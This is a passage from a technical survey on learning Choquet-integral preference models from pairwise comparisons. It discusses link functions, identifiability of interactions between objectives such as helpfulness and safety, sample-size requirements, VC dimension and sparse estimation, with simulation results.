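subject to monotonicity, which is still a set of linear inequalities. This function is concave, so a solver cannot get stuck at an inferior local peak.

Noise does not make up for badly chosen pairs. If every answer in the data is more helpful than it is safe, the choices still cannot separate $\theta(\text{safety})$ from $\theta(\text{help, safety})$. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues note that this can happen whenever two minima are equal throughout a data set, although the monotonicity constraints sometimes help.

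### Why the frequency of choices measures value

If one answer beats another in 73% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are about 1. If it wins 88%, they are about 2, and under the logistic curve its lead in value is about twice as large. A judge who never made errors would choose the better answer every time in both cases, so the analyst would learn only which answer was better.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rewards learned from comparisons of behaviour. Unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour determine the reward for every possible step if the errors are logistic and their sensitivity is known. Error-free comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they reveal little more than their order. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result for noisy comparisons relies "very heavily on the precise structure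 of the decision noise" and on infinite data.

An example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows why the size of a difference in reward can matter. A safe action brings a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a gain. The risk is worth taking only if the gain exceeds 10. An error-free judge of single outcomes prefers the gain to 0, and 0 to the loss, whether the gain is 9 or 11. But if the log-odds of a preference are a tenth of the difference in reward, a noisy judge prefers 0 to the loss in 73% of comparisons, and prefers the gain to 0 in 75% if the gain is 11 and 71% if it is 9.

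The same reasoning gives the interaction between two binary objectives. Suppose a judge repeatedly compares a neutral answer with three others: one that is satisfactory only on help, one that is satisfactory only on safety, and one that is satisfactory on both. If help alone has weight $a$ and safety alone has weight $b$, the log-odds of beating the neutral answer are $L_H=\beta a$, $L_S=\beta b$ and $L_{HS}=\beta$. It follows that

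$$I=1-a-b=\frac{L_{HS}-L_H-L_S}{L_{HS}}.$$

With $\beta=2$, the original judge, whose weights are 0.3 and 0.4, prefers the three answers over the fourth 65%, 69% and 88% of the time. The log-odds are 0.6, 0.8 and 2, which give the correct interaction of 0.3. An error-free order of the four answers would be consistent with any interaction between −1 and 1.

Another judge has win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. The log-odds are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.99, so the interaction is about zero. This calculation works only if the analyst estimates the sensitivity $\beta$. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 would limit even a perfect answer to a 73% win rate, so each objective alone would get a weight of 1 and the interaction would be −1.

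Some published models fix the sensitivity. In *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs*, a study of transport choices, Dubey, Cats and colleagues (2021) set the scale by fixing the variance of a random error at 1, and they require the capacity to total 1. Their simplest model with four attributes has only 14 capacity weights and four constants for the alternatives. If travellers were more consistent than the fixed variance implies, some of that consistency could appear as a negative interaction.

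### How far the interaction depends on the curve

The logistic curve is one of several that analysts use. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) describes a family of models in which a person perceives each option's value with a random error and picks the option that seems better. Errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, produce the logistic curve. Normally distributed errors produce the cumulative normal curve, which is the basis of the Thurstone–Mosteller model (*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, 2026).

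The normal curve approaches 0 and 1 faster, so it converts the same win rates into different gaps in value. The table applies both curves to the judge with win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%:

| | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of help alone over neutral | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Lead of safety alone over neutral | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Lead of both over neutral | 1.99 | 1.18 |
| Interaction, as a share of the total value | 0.00 | −0.04 |
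| Predicted win rate of both over help alone | 73% | 71% |

The logistic and normal curves disagree only slightly here, but they disagree more when the judge is more consistent. For win rates of 95%, 95% and 99.8%, the logistic curve gives an interaction of 0.05 and the normal curve gives −0.14. If the curve could be any increasing function, the three rates would give only an order, because for every interaction between −1 and 1, some curve would fit the rates.

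The last row of the table gives a way to test the two curves. If the answer that satisfies both objectives beats the helpful one in 73% of comparisons, the logistic curve fits and the normal curve does not. At 71%, the normal curve would fit better, and at 80%, neither would fit. Telling 73% from 71% takes many comparisons, but the curves can be easier to tell apart using pairs with higher win rates.

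This extra comparison also gives the sign of the interaction without any assumption about the curve's shape. As before, the interaction is positive exactly when adding safety improves a helpful answer more than a neutral one. If the same increasing curve applies to both pairs, then

$$I>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(\text{both}\succ\text{help alone})>P(\text{safety alone}\succ\text{neutral}).$$

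If safety alone beats neutral 73% of the time, and safety and help together beat help alone at the same rate, the two don't interact. If the second rate is 71%, the interaction is negative. Its size is harder to determine, because with rates of 73%, 73%, 88% and 71%, any interaction between −1 and 0 is possible under some increasing curve.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) studies learning from preferences when the link function is unknown. In its experiments, an earlier method that assumed the wrong link function still recovered the sign of differences in value, but not their size. An interaction is a difference between two such differences, so an error in their sizes can reverse its sign, as the 95% example shows.

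Analysts can also estimate the weights without specifying the curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for training language models and traces the idea to economists' work on binary choice in the 1970s and 1980s. One estimator from that period, maximum score, doesn't assume a particular curve, but its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators. This approach is also poorly suited to binary objectives, because they produce only a few different gaps in value and the data don't determine the curve's shape between them.

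Real votes do not always fit either curve. Makur and Singh test both on the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people choose between responses from two language models. They estimate a single value for each model from a random half of the votes and measure how far the win rates in the other half depart from the predictions. They compare this departure with a threshold from simulated data that follow the curve exactly. For small groups of models, the departure exceeded the threshold in only about 10% of the random splits, but for 21 models it did so in about 60%.

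The failure may have a cause other than the curve. The test treats the order in which the two responses appear as part of the data, so if people tended to favour the response shown first, that would also count against both curves. Cycles in people's preferences would too. The result still shows that an analyst should not assume the logistic curve just because it is standard.

### When the answers become perfectly consistent

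As $\beta$ grows, the curve turns into a step, and the numerical information disappears. The table gives the original judge's win rates against the neutral answer at different levels of sensitivity:

| $\beta$ | Help alone | Safety alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 82% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 95% | 98% | 99.995% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 99.97% | almost 100% |

The interaction is 0.3 in every row, but it becomes harder to measure as $\beta$ increases. At $\beta=10$, the judge chooses the neutral answer over the fully satisfactory one about once in 22,000 comparisons. An analyst with a few hundred comparisons would probably see no such choice and could not tell this judge from one with $\beta=20$. Comparing answers that are closer in value reduces this problem, because the judge then chooses the worse answer more often.

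When a data set contains no reversals and some capacity fits it, the likelihood keeps rising with $\beta$, so $\beta$ has no finite best estimate. Once $\beta$ is large enough, every capacity that strictly satisfies the preferences predicts them almost perfectly. The likelihood is then nearly the same for all these capacities, so the analyst can only narrow the capacity down to the polytope from the error-free case.

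Software that caps $\beta$ will still return an estimate. The three comparisons in the fitting example allowed any interaction between −0.5 and 0.33. The weight of safety alone affects only one of them, and raising it always makes that choice more likely, so its estimate goes to the limit of 1. As the cap rises, the weight of help alone approaches 0.4375, the value that maximum margin gave. The software would report an interaction of about −0.44. This estimate comes from the cap and the absence of errors, so it is not the strong evidence of substitutes that it appears to be.

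A penalty can push the estimate the other way. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute values of the Möbius coefficients to prevent overfitting. For two objectives, this sum is 1 if the interaction is zero or positive and $1+2|I|$ if it is negative, so the penalty discourages substitutes but not complements. With the same three comparisons and no cap on $\beta$, the penalty would favour an interaction of zero or more.

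### Whether errors measure value

The model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the gap in value. This may not hold for comparisons with a neutral answer, where the other answer is at least as good on every objective and a careful judge has no reason to choose the neutral one. If errors occur because judges overlook a safety flaw, the error rate may reflect how easy the flaw is to see rather than how much it matters.

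Judges may also take less care with some pairs than with others. Suppose help and safety do not interact, and each alone beats neutral 73% of the time when judges pay full attention. If judges are half as sensitive when both answers are unhelpful, safety alone will beat neutral only 62% of the time. An answer with both will still beat help alone 73% of the time, so the test for the sign of the interaction will wrongly indicate that the objectives are complements.

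When a comparison involves a trade-off, a person may find the two options incomparable, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. If the person has to choose anyway, the choice may be random and may change the next time. A judge who picks a helpful but unsafe answer over a safe but unhelpful one half the time might value the two equally or might have no settled view of their relative value. Pooling annotators who disagree can also produce a 50% win rate, even if each annotator is consistent.

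Experiments have also tested which quantity people compare. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 50 people learned the rewards in a delivery game and then gave 1,812 preferences between short clips of a vehicle's route. Researchers usually assume that people compare the partial return, which is the total reward collected during each clip. The alternative is regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A vehicle that has just started towards a distant goal has collected little reward, but its regret is zero if it is taking the best route.

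When both models used the logistic curve, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. Assuming the wrong quantity in a reward model may distort the estimated weights.

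Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the people instead of the model. They used the same kind of delivery game and measured whether each intervention brought people's choices closer to a chosen model than the choices of a control group:

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
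|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity for each clip | 39 to 43 | Closer | Closer |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Closer | Closer |
| Training, then testing in a different game | 10 | Closer | No clear change |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Closer | No significant change |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about better decision-making. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to direct attention to expected future rewards instead moved people's choices significantly towards the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. The control group's choices were also close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.

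The groups were small, and the interventions changed the quantity that people judged by, not the shape of the link function. The experiments do show that the wording of a question can affect what the answers measure. The interventions usually improved the learned rewards too, but training people to use partial return made the rewards worse in the original game.

Such training would be risky in a study of interactions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check whether the learned rewards were right because they had taught everyone the true ones, but nobody knows in advance how a judge values help and safety together. If the training taught judges to rate each objective separately and add the ratings, their answers would fit an additive model even if they had previously cared about the combination.

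## How many comparisons are needed: theory

Even if judges answer exactly as the logistic model assumes, a study can miss an interaction in three ways. The first is a failure of coverage, where some of the weights don't affect any of the answers. The second is a failure of rank, where every weight affects some answers, but in too few combinations to estimate them all separately. The third is a failure of precision, where the interaction is too small to distinguish from the randomness in the judge's choices. Repeating the same comparisons helps only with precision.

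### Coverage

The Choquet integral multiplies each layer of an answer's scores by the weight of one set, so a set's weight affects the answer's value only if every objective in the set scores higher than every objective outside it. If safety outscores help in every answer, the choices do not depend on $\mu(\text{help})$ and cannot determine the interaction. With more objectives, the choices do not depend on the weight of any set that contains help but not safety, and the interaction index uses all those weights.

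The layers of one answer use nested sets: all the objectives, then all but the lowest-scoring one, and so on. One answer can therefore use at most one set of each size. The most numerous sets are those that contain half the objectives, rounded down if necessary, and each of them needs its own answer. The number of answers must then be at least the central binomial coefficient,

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}=\frac{n!}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor!\,\lceil n/2\rceil!}.$$

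For five objectives this is 5!/(2! × 3!) = 10. Well-chosen answers achieve the minimum, because it is always possible to sort the sets into this many nested sequences. The table compares this number with the number of unknowns, including the sensitivity $\beta$:

| Objectives | Answers needed to use every weight | Unknowns, full capacity | Unknowns, 2-additive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 15 |
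| 10 | 252 | 1,023 | 55 |
| 19 | 92,378 | 524,287 | 190 |

Each comparison involves two answers, so the minimum number of comparisons is half as large, at 5, 126 or 46,189. In practice it may be higher, because a layer that both answers share cancels out.

Coverage is much easier with a 2-additive capacity. The data only have to contain each pair of objectives in both orders, and two answers can do that for any number of objectives if the second reverses the order of the scores in the first.

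When coverage is incomplete, some of the minima in the formula are equal throughout the data, so the analyst can merge them. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues use this to look for a simpler model. They state that a $k$-additive capacity can reproduce the values that any full capacity gives to the data if, for each set of more than $k$ objectives, some set of at most $k$ objectives has the same minimum throughout the data.

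This can fail because of monotonicity. Suppose the data contain every binary alternative on help, safety and clarity except the one that satisfies only help and safety. In these data, the minimum of all three objectives equals the minimum of help and safety, so a 2-additive capacity should be enough. But if the weight is 0.5 for each objective alone, for help and clarity together, and for safety and clarity together, a 2-additive capacity would have to give help and safety together a weight of 1.5, which is more than the weight of 1 for all three. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues warn that merging terms may violate monotonicity, but they don't include this warning in their formal result.

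### Rank

If a judge repeats a comparison often enough, the win rate gives the log-odds, which give one linear equation in the products $\theta(A)=\beta\,m(A)$. A full capacity on five objectives has 31 such products, so the analyst needs at least 31 independent equations, or at least 15 if the capacity is 2-additive.

If the analyst knows the log-odds for A against B and for B against C, the model implies the log-odds for A against C. Comparing A with C can test the model, but it adds no independent equation for the weights. A set of $m$ answers therefore gives at most $m-1$ independent equations, however many pairs the judge compares. With five objectives, a full capacity needs at least 32 answers, which is also the number of binary alternatives.

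A published rule shows what happens when an analyst checks coverage but not rank. Mohebbi, Achiche and Baron (2020), in *A Fuzzy-based Framework to Support Multicriteria Design of Mechatronic Systems*, evaluate designs for a camera-guided drone on machine intelligence, reliability, complexity, flexibility and cost. They fit a full capacity to overall ratings and, citing an earlier book, give 10 as the minimum number of rated examples for five objectives. This is the central binomial coefficient. (For even numbers of objectives, their printed formula omits a factor, and it would give 30,240 instead of 252 for ten objectives.)

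Each example involves up to four of the 30 unknown weights, so ten examples can cover all of them. But ten ratings give only ten equations, which leaves at least 20 dimensions of uncertainty, except in special cases where monotonicity fixes the remaining weights.

The same problem is easier to see with three objectives, for which the rule gives three examples. Suppose a judge rates these answers, with scores for help, safety and clarity:

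| Answer | Value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | ½ μ(help, safety) + ½ μ(help) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0.5) | ½ μ(safety, clarity) + ½ μ(safety) | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | ½ μ(help, clarity) + ½ μ(clarity) | 0.5 |

The table lists all six unknown weights. Substituting the three equations into the interaction index reduces the interaction between help and safety to $\mu(\text{clarity})-\mu(\text{help})$, which the ratings do not determine. One capacity that fits the ratings gives weights of 0 to help, 0.25 to safety and 0.5 to clarity, so its interaction between help and safety is 0.5. Another gives 0.5 to help, 0.25 to safety and 0 to clarity, so its interaction is −0.5. Both capacities are monotone, and in both the ratings determine the weights of the pairs.

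Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that their equations may have too low a rank to give a single solution, leaving a whole region of solutions. They narrow this region by adding the designer's views on the importance of objectives and the order of interactions, so those views partly determine results that appear to come from the ratings. The capacity they report also breaks monotonicity, because it gives machine intelligence alone a weight of 0.33 but machine intelligence together with flexibility a weight of 0.30.

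### Precision

Suppose the analyst compares the right answers and only needs enough repetitions. A judge with a sensitivity of 2 gives help and safety a weight of 0.4 each and both together a weight of 1, so the interaction is 0.2. Against a neutral answer, an answer with only help or only safety has log-odds of 0.8, and an answer with both has log-odds of 2. The interaction in log-odds is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4.

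If the true log-odds of a comparison are $L$ and the judge repeats it $m$ times, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}=\frac{2+e^{L}+e^{-L}}{m},\qquad p=\sigma(L).$$

To detect an effect $\Delta$ with 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist, the total number of comparisons must be about

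$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the estimated effect multiplied by the total number of comparisons. The table applies this formula to three studies, each of which divides the comparisons equally among its pairs:

| Study | Log-odds | V | Δ | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: compare help, safety and both with neutral | 0.8, 0.8, 2 | 3 × (4.67 + 4.67 + 9.52) = 56.6 | 0.4 | about 2,780 |
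| Interaction: add help with safety present and with safety absent | 1.2, 0.8 | 2 × (5.62 + 4.67) = 20.6 | 0.4 | about 1,010 |
| Weight of help: compare help with neutral | 0.8 | 4.67 | 0.8 | about 58 |

The second study estimates the interaction more efficiently. The options in each of its pairs differ only in help, and the interaction is the difference between the two log-odds.

Nyarko and Schwabe (2018), in *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes*, explain why pairs of this kind work better. They code each attribute as −1 or +1 and model the interaction between two attributes as a coefficient on the product of their codes. If both attributes change between two options, the product stays the same, so the comparison gives no direct information about the interaction. In the study that uses only neutral comparisons, this happens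 when the option with both qualities is compared with neutral. That comparison takes a third of the judge's time but serves only to cancel the separate effects of help and safety.

In the example, estimating the interaction still takes about 17 times as many comparisons as estimating the weight of help, because the interaction is half as large and its variance is 4.4 times as high. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a similar figure for ordinary experiments. An interaction in those experiments has twice the standard error of a main effect, which requires four times the data, and the post assumes it is half as large, which requires four times as much again.

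The ratio of 17 is therefore not a constant. If the weights of help and safety were 0.45 each, the interaction would be 0.1, and the efficient study would need about 4,000 comparisons. The judge's sensitivity matters too, as these figures for the original interaction of 0.2 show:

| Sensitivity | Interaction, neutral comparisons only | Interaction, help with and without safety | Weight of help |
|---|---|---|---|
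| 1 | 7,890 | 3,350 | 205 |
| 2 | 2,780 | 1,010 | 58 |
| 5 | 3,990 | 500 | 19 |
| 10 | 130,000 | 1,810 | 28 |

Interactions are hard to estimate when the judge's choices are too noisy, or so consistent that there are too few reversals to measure. The normal approximation is rough in the bottom row, where one answer almost always wins, but the jump to 130,000 reflects how rarely a very consistent judge chooses the neutral answer over the fully satisfactory one.

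With more objectives, one comparison can provide information about many interactions at once. The next table gives Nyarko and Schwabe's measure of information per comparison for five binary objectives, according to how many of them differ between the two options:

| Objectives that differ | Separate effects | Pair interactions | Three-way interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
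| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Comparing options that differ on every objective is best for estimating the separate effect of each objective, but it provides no information about interactions between pairs of objectives. Estimating those interactions requires comparing options that differ on about half of the objectives. These results assume that the two options in each comparison are about equally likely to win.

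Under that assumption, testing all the interactions together takes far fewer comparisons than testing them separately. With ten objectives and a 2-additive capacity, a balanced design in which the two options compared differ on five objectives would need about 1,400 comparisons to detect an interaction of 0.4 in log-odds in any of the 45 pairs of objectives. Testing each pair separately would take about 785 comparisons per pair, or about 35,000 in total. But judges using the balanced design would have to weigh five differences at once, which may make them less consistent.

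A harder problem is that interactions get smaller as the number of objectives grows. In a 2-additive capacity, monotonicity limits the total size of all the interactions to at most 1, so with ten objectives their average size cannot exceed 0.022. At a sensitivity of 2, detecting an interaction of 0.02 would take about 141,000 comparisons, even with the balanced design. A study of ten objectives could realistically find a few strong interactions, but not measure all 45.

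### The flexibility of the Choquet integral

Estimating weights is harder than predicting choices, for which learning theory has a separate measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can shatter, meaning that it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling those examples yes or no. A family with a high VC dimension can fit even random labels on many examples, so a good fit to that many examples is no evidence that it will predict new ones. In the worst case, the amount of data needed for reliable prediction grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

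Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral*, study rules that accept an option if its Choquet integral exceeds a threshold. They prove that the VC dimension of these rules lies between the central binomial coefficient and $2^n$.

The lower bound uses an antichain, a collection of sets in which no set contains another. For five objectives, take the ten binary alternatives that satisfy exactly two objectives each, and label any four of them "yes" and the other six "no". Give the pair of objectives satisfied by each "yes" alternative a Möbius coefficient of 1/4, and give every other set a coefficient of 0. Each "yes" alternative is then worth 1/4, because it satisfies its own pair and no other, and each "no" alternative is worth 0, so a threshold of 1/8 separates them. The same construction works for any labelling, so the rules shatter all ten alternatives.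 Sperner proved in 1928 that no antichain on five objectives has more than ten sets, which is why the same number appears in the coverage count.

The upper bound follows from the sum of minima. The integral is linear in $2^n-1$ minima, and the VC dimension of linear rules with a threshold is one more than the number of features. Counting the minima in the same way gives an upper bound for 2-additive capacities, while Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani's construction gives $\binom{n}{2}$ as the lower one:

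| Objectives | VC dimension, full capacity | VC dimension, 2-additive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 to 32 | 10 to 16 |
| 10 | 252 to 1,024 | 45 to 56 |
| 19 | 92,378 to 524,288 | 171 to 191 |

The lower bounds also apply to comparisons. In the five-objective example, suppose the judge compares each of the ten options with an answer that scores 0.05 on every objective. That answer is worth 0.05 under any capacity, while an accepted option is worth at least 0.1 and a rejected one is worth 0, so every pattern of ten choices fits some capacity.

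These bounds show that monotonicity does not make the model much less flexible than its number of weights suggests. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani conclude that overfitting is a danger and that limiting the size of interactions is a suitable remedy. They also note that the VC dimension describes a worst case, and that some methods with an infinite VC dimension predict well in practice.

### Why predictions can be right when the weights are not

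Incomplete coverage does not harm predictions if new answers have the same gaps as the old ones. If safety outscores help in every future answer, the value of help without safety is never used, and every capacity that fits the data makes the same predictions.

Estimation errors are also less likely to change the predicted ranking when answers differ greatly in value. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the fact that an error in estimating the difference between two answers' values cannot reverse their order if it is smaller than the true difference. If an analyst gives help and safety weights of 0.5 each when the true weights are 0.4 each, the model loses the interaction. But it still ranks an answer with both qualities first, one that is only helpful second, and a neutral answer last.

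They turn this into a bound on accuracy, the share of pairs that a fitted model orders correctly. With high probability,

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \max_{t>0}\Bigl[P\bigl(|\text{true difference}|\ge t\bigr)-\frac{D\times\text{complexity}}{t^2\,\lambda}\Bigr].$$

The complexity term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and $D$ is a constant. The quantity $\lambda$, called connectivity, measures how well the compared pairs distinguish reward functions that differ on the test answers. It is zero if two candidate reward functions agree on every compared pair but disagree on the test answers. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the predictions may still be good if the analyst happens to choose a suitable function.

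Tests on four public preference data sets fit this account. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on answers from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose data set. The model trained on SHP, which had high connectivity to the test answers, was right 78% of the time. HH-RLHF had larger differences in reward than SHP but about a fifth of the connectivity, and the model trained on it was right 74% of the time. UltraFeedback's own training data had the largest differences and fairly high connectivity, and the model trained on it was right 82% of the time. Four data sets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences, and high accuracy would not show that a model had estimated the interactions correctly.

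### Error bounds for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate when the reward is linear in $d$ known features. A scaled Choquet integral has this form if the scores are known: the features are the minima and the coefficients are the products $\theta(A)$. If the comparisons vary every feature independently, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

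$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\ \le\ C^2\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}.$$

$\Sigma$ is the average over the $n$ comparisons of the feature difference times its transpose. The left side is therefore the average squared error in the estimated log-odds for the pairs in the data, not the error in the weights. When safety always outscores help, the analyst can raise $\theta(\text{help})$ and lower $\theta(\text{help, safety})$ by the same amount without changing the left side. If some direction has no variation, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$ and a matching term to the right side, but the error in that direction still does not shrink as $n$ grows.

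$R$ limits the size of the rewards, and $\gamma$ is the information in a comparison with log-odds of $R$. $\gamma$ falls from 0.105 when $R=2$ to 0.000045 when $R=10$, so the guarantee becomes very weak for consistent judges. The constant $C$ is also unspecified, so the bound is useless for choosing a sample size, but it shows how the error depends on the number of features. For the same average error, a full capacity on ten objectives needs up to about 19 times as many comparisons as a 2-additive one (1,023 unknowns against 55), other things being equal. No method can improve on this scaling without further assumptions, because the best possible squared error is also proportional to $d/n$.

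Small average errors do not guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected. The loss occurs because an option that the data represent poorly can look best if its reward is overestimated. With a cautious rule that lowers the fitted reward of such options according to their uncertainty, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

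They also suggest choosing the next pair to compare as the one whose difference in features the earlier data cover least. In the example where safety always outscores help, the analyst would then ask about answers that score higher on help than on safety.

### What simplifying assumptions save and cost

If three or more objectives interact jointly, more data will not correct the error of a 2-additive model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the model in the chosen family that is closest to the judge's true choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. When the 2-additive restriction is wrong, the fitted model therefore depends on which pairs the analyst collected.

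The judge with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 1 illustrates this for an analyst who fits an additive model. Adding help changes the log-odds by 0.8 without safety and by 1.2 with it. If half the comparisons are with safety and half without, the fitted effect of help converges to 0.99. If three quarters are without safety, it converges to 0.89. More comparisons can make either estimate as precise as the analyst likes, but neither matches the effect of help on this judge, with or without safety.

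Sparsity is a more flexible assumption. It says that only $k$ of the $d$ coefficients differ from zero, without saying which. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that the best possible squared error then falls from the order of $d/n$ to

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

For a full capacity on ten objectives with 20 nonzero coefficients, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 79, compared with 1,023 without sparsity, which is a 13-fold reduction if constants are ignored. The figure of 79 is close to the 55 coefficients of a 2-additive capacity, but the sparse capacity can also include a few interactions among three or more objectives.

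Achieving this rate means trying every possible choice of 20 coefficients, which is impractical. The usual substitute penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Yao and colleagues show that its squared error is on the order of $(k\log d)/n$, nearly the best possible, but only if the features in the data do not overlap too much. Otherwise, their proof guarantees only the square root of that rate, so halving the squared error takes four times as many comparisons.

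The minima in a Choquet integral are strongly correlated. If scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is 0.61 between the help score and the minimum of help and safety, and 0.83 between the lowest of four scores and the lowest of those four and a fifth. A simple condition that guarantees the faster rate is that correlations between standardised features are at most $1/(32k)$, which is about 0.03 even if only one coefficient is nonzero. The correlations between the minima are far above this limit, so an analyst cannot assume the faster rate.

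In Yao and colleagues' tests, the penalty improved the accuracy of language-model reward models by 0.9% when they trained the whole model and by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer. The features were internal outputs of a language model, not named objectives, so the results do not show that human preferences have few interactions.

Whether a judge's preferences are sparse also depends on how the analyst represents them. If a judge values an answer by the lowest of its five scores, only one Möbius coefficient is nonzero. Using the highest score is an equally simple rule, but all 31 coefficients are nonzero because the formula for a maximum in terms of minima includes every nonempty set of scores. The penalty would therefore suit a judge who uses the lowest score but distort the weights of one who uses the highest.

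## Experiments with simulated and real decision makers

In a simulation, researchers choose a capacity, generate comparisons from it and check whether an algorithm can recover it. Real people's capacities are unknown, so studies of real data usually measure how well a model predicts new judgements. A model can predict well even when its estimated interactions are wrong, and researchers can measure the size of that error in simulations.

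### Learning a sparse capacity

*Learning sparse representations of preferences within Choquet expected utility theory* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2022) began a series of studies of capacities with few nonzero Möbius coefficients. The series first dealt with decisions under uncertainty, and Herin's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preference Models* (2025), applies the approach to several objectives. The thesis explains why the usual penalty, on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, can select the wrong coefficients even with unlimited data.

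The problem arises because minima are strongly correlated. Whether the penalty is reliable depends on how well the features that matter predict a minimum whose true coefficient is zero, in an ordinary regression with all features standardised. If the true coefficients of the features that matter are all positive, the penalty is reliable only if the regression coefficients add up to less than 1 in absolute value. Herin's example is a judge of three objectives who combines the average score with the lowest score. If the scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and every coefficient is penalised, the regression coefficients for the minimum of two scores add up to 1.07, so the condition fails. Herin's algorithms don't penalise the coefficients of single objectives, which removes those objectives from the sum and leaves 0.46, so the condition holds.

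The thesis proposes an adaptive penalty, which works in three steps:

1. Fit a full capacity with a penalty on the squares of the coefficients.
2. Give each set of two or more objectives its own penalty, which is larger if the set's coefficient was small in step 1.
3. Fit the capacity again with these penalties on the absolute values. This is a linear programme that includes all the monotonicity constraints.

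Herin chooses the overall strength of the penalty by cross-validation, taking the strongest penalty whose error on held-out comparisons is within one standard error of the lowest.

The main test uses 20 random capacities on eight objectives, each with about ten nonzero coefficients out of 255. For each capacity, the algorithm receives 250 comparisons between options with random scores, along with the exact scores. The simulated judge's estimate of each option's value is off by up to 0.03, and the judge reports indifference if the two estimates differ by less than 0.03. It does so in half of the comparisons.

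| Method | Prediction loss | Nonzero coefficients | Squared distance from the true coefficients | Selected coefficients that are truly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive penalty | 0.07 | 16 | 0.05 | 74% |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.07 | 25 | 0.07 | 82% |
| No penalty | 0.09 | 207 | 1.57 | 97% |
| 2-additive capacity | 0.37 | 22 | 0.61 | 95% |

The prediction loss measures how badly a model violates new preferences, not the share it predicts wrongly. The model without a penalty has almost as low a loss as the adaptive one, but the squared distance of its coefficients from the true ones is about 30 times as large.

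Even with the adaptive penalty, about three quarters of the selected coefficients are truly zero. Some of these may belong to single objectives, which the penalty exempts, rather than to interactions, but Herin doesn't count the two kinds separately. The thesis reports that only 1% of the coefficients left out of the model should have been included. Since the model leaves out about 239 coefficients, it misses roughly two of the ten that are truly nonzero.

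The adaptive penalty does better on simpler capacities. One simulated judge has eight objectives and puts a weight of 0.7 on the lowest score. The adaptive penalty recovers this judge's capacity exactly, while the ordinary penalty adds false coefficients. A 2-additive model cannot represent the capacity and has a prediction loss of 0.535, compared with 0.039 for the adaptive penalty.

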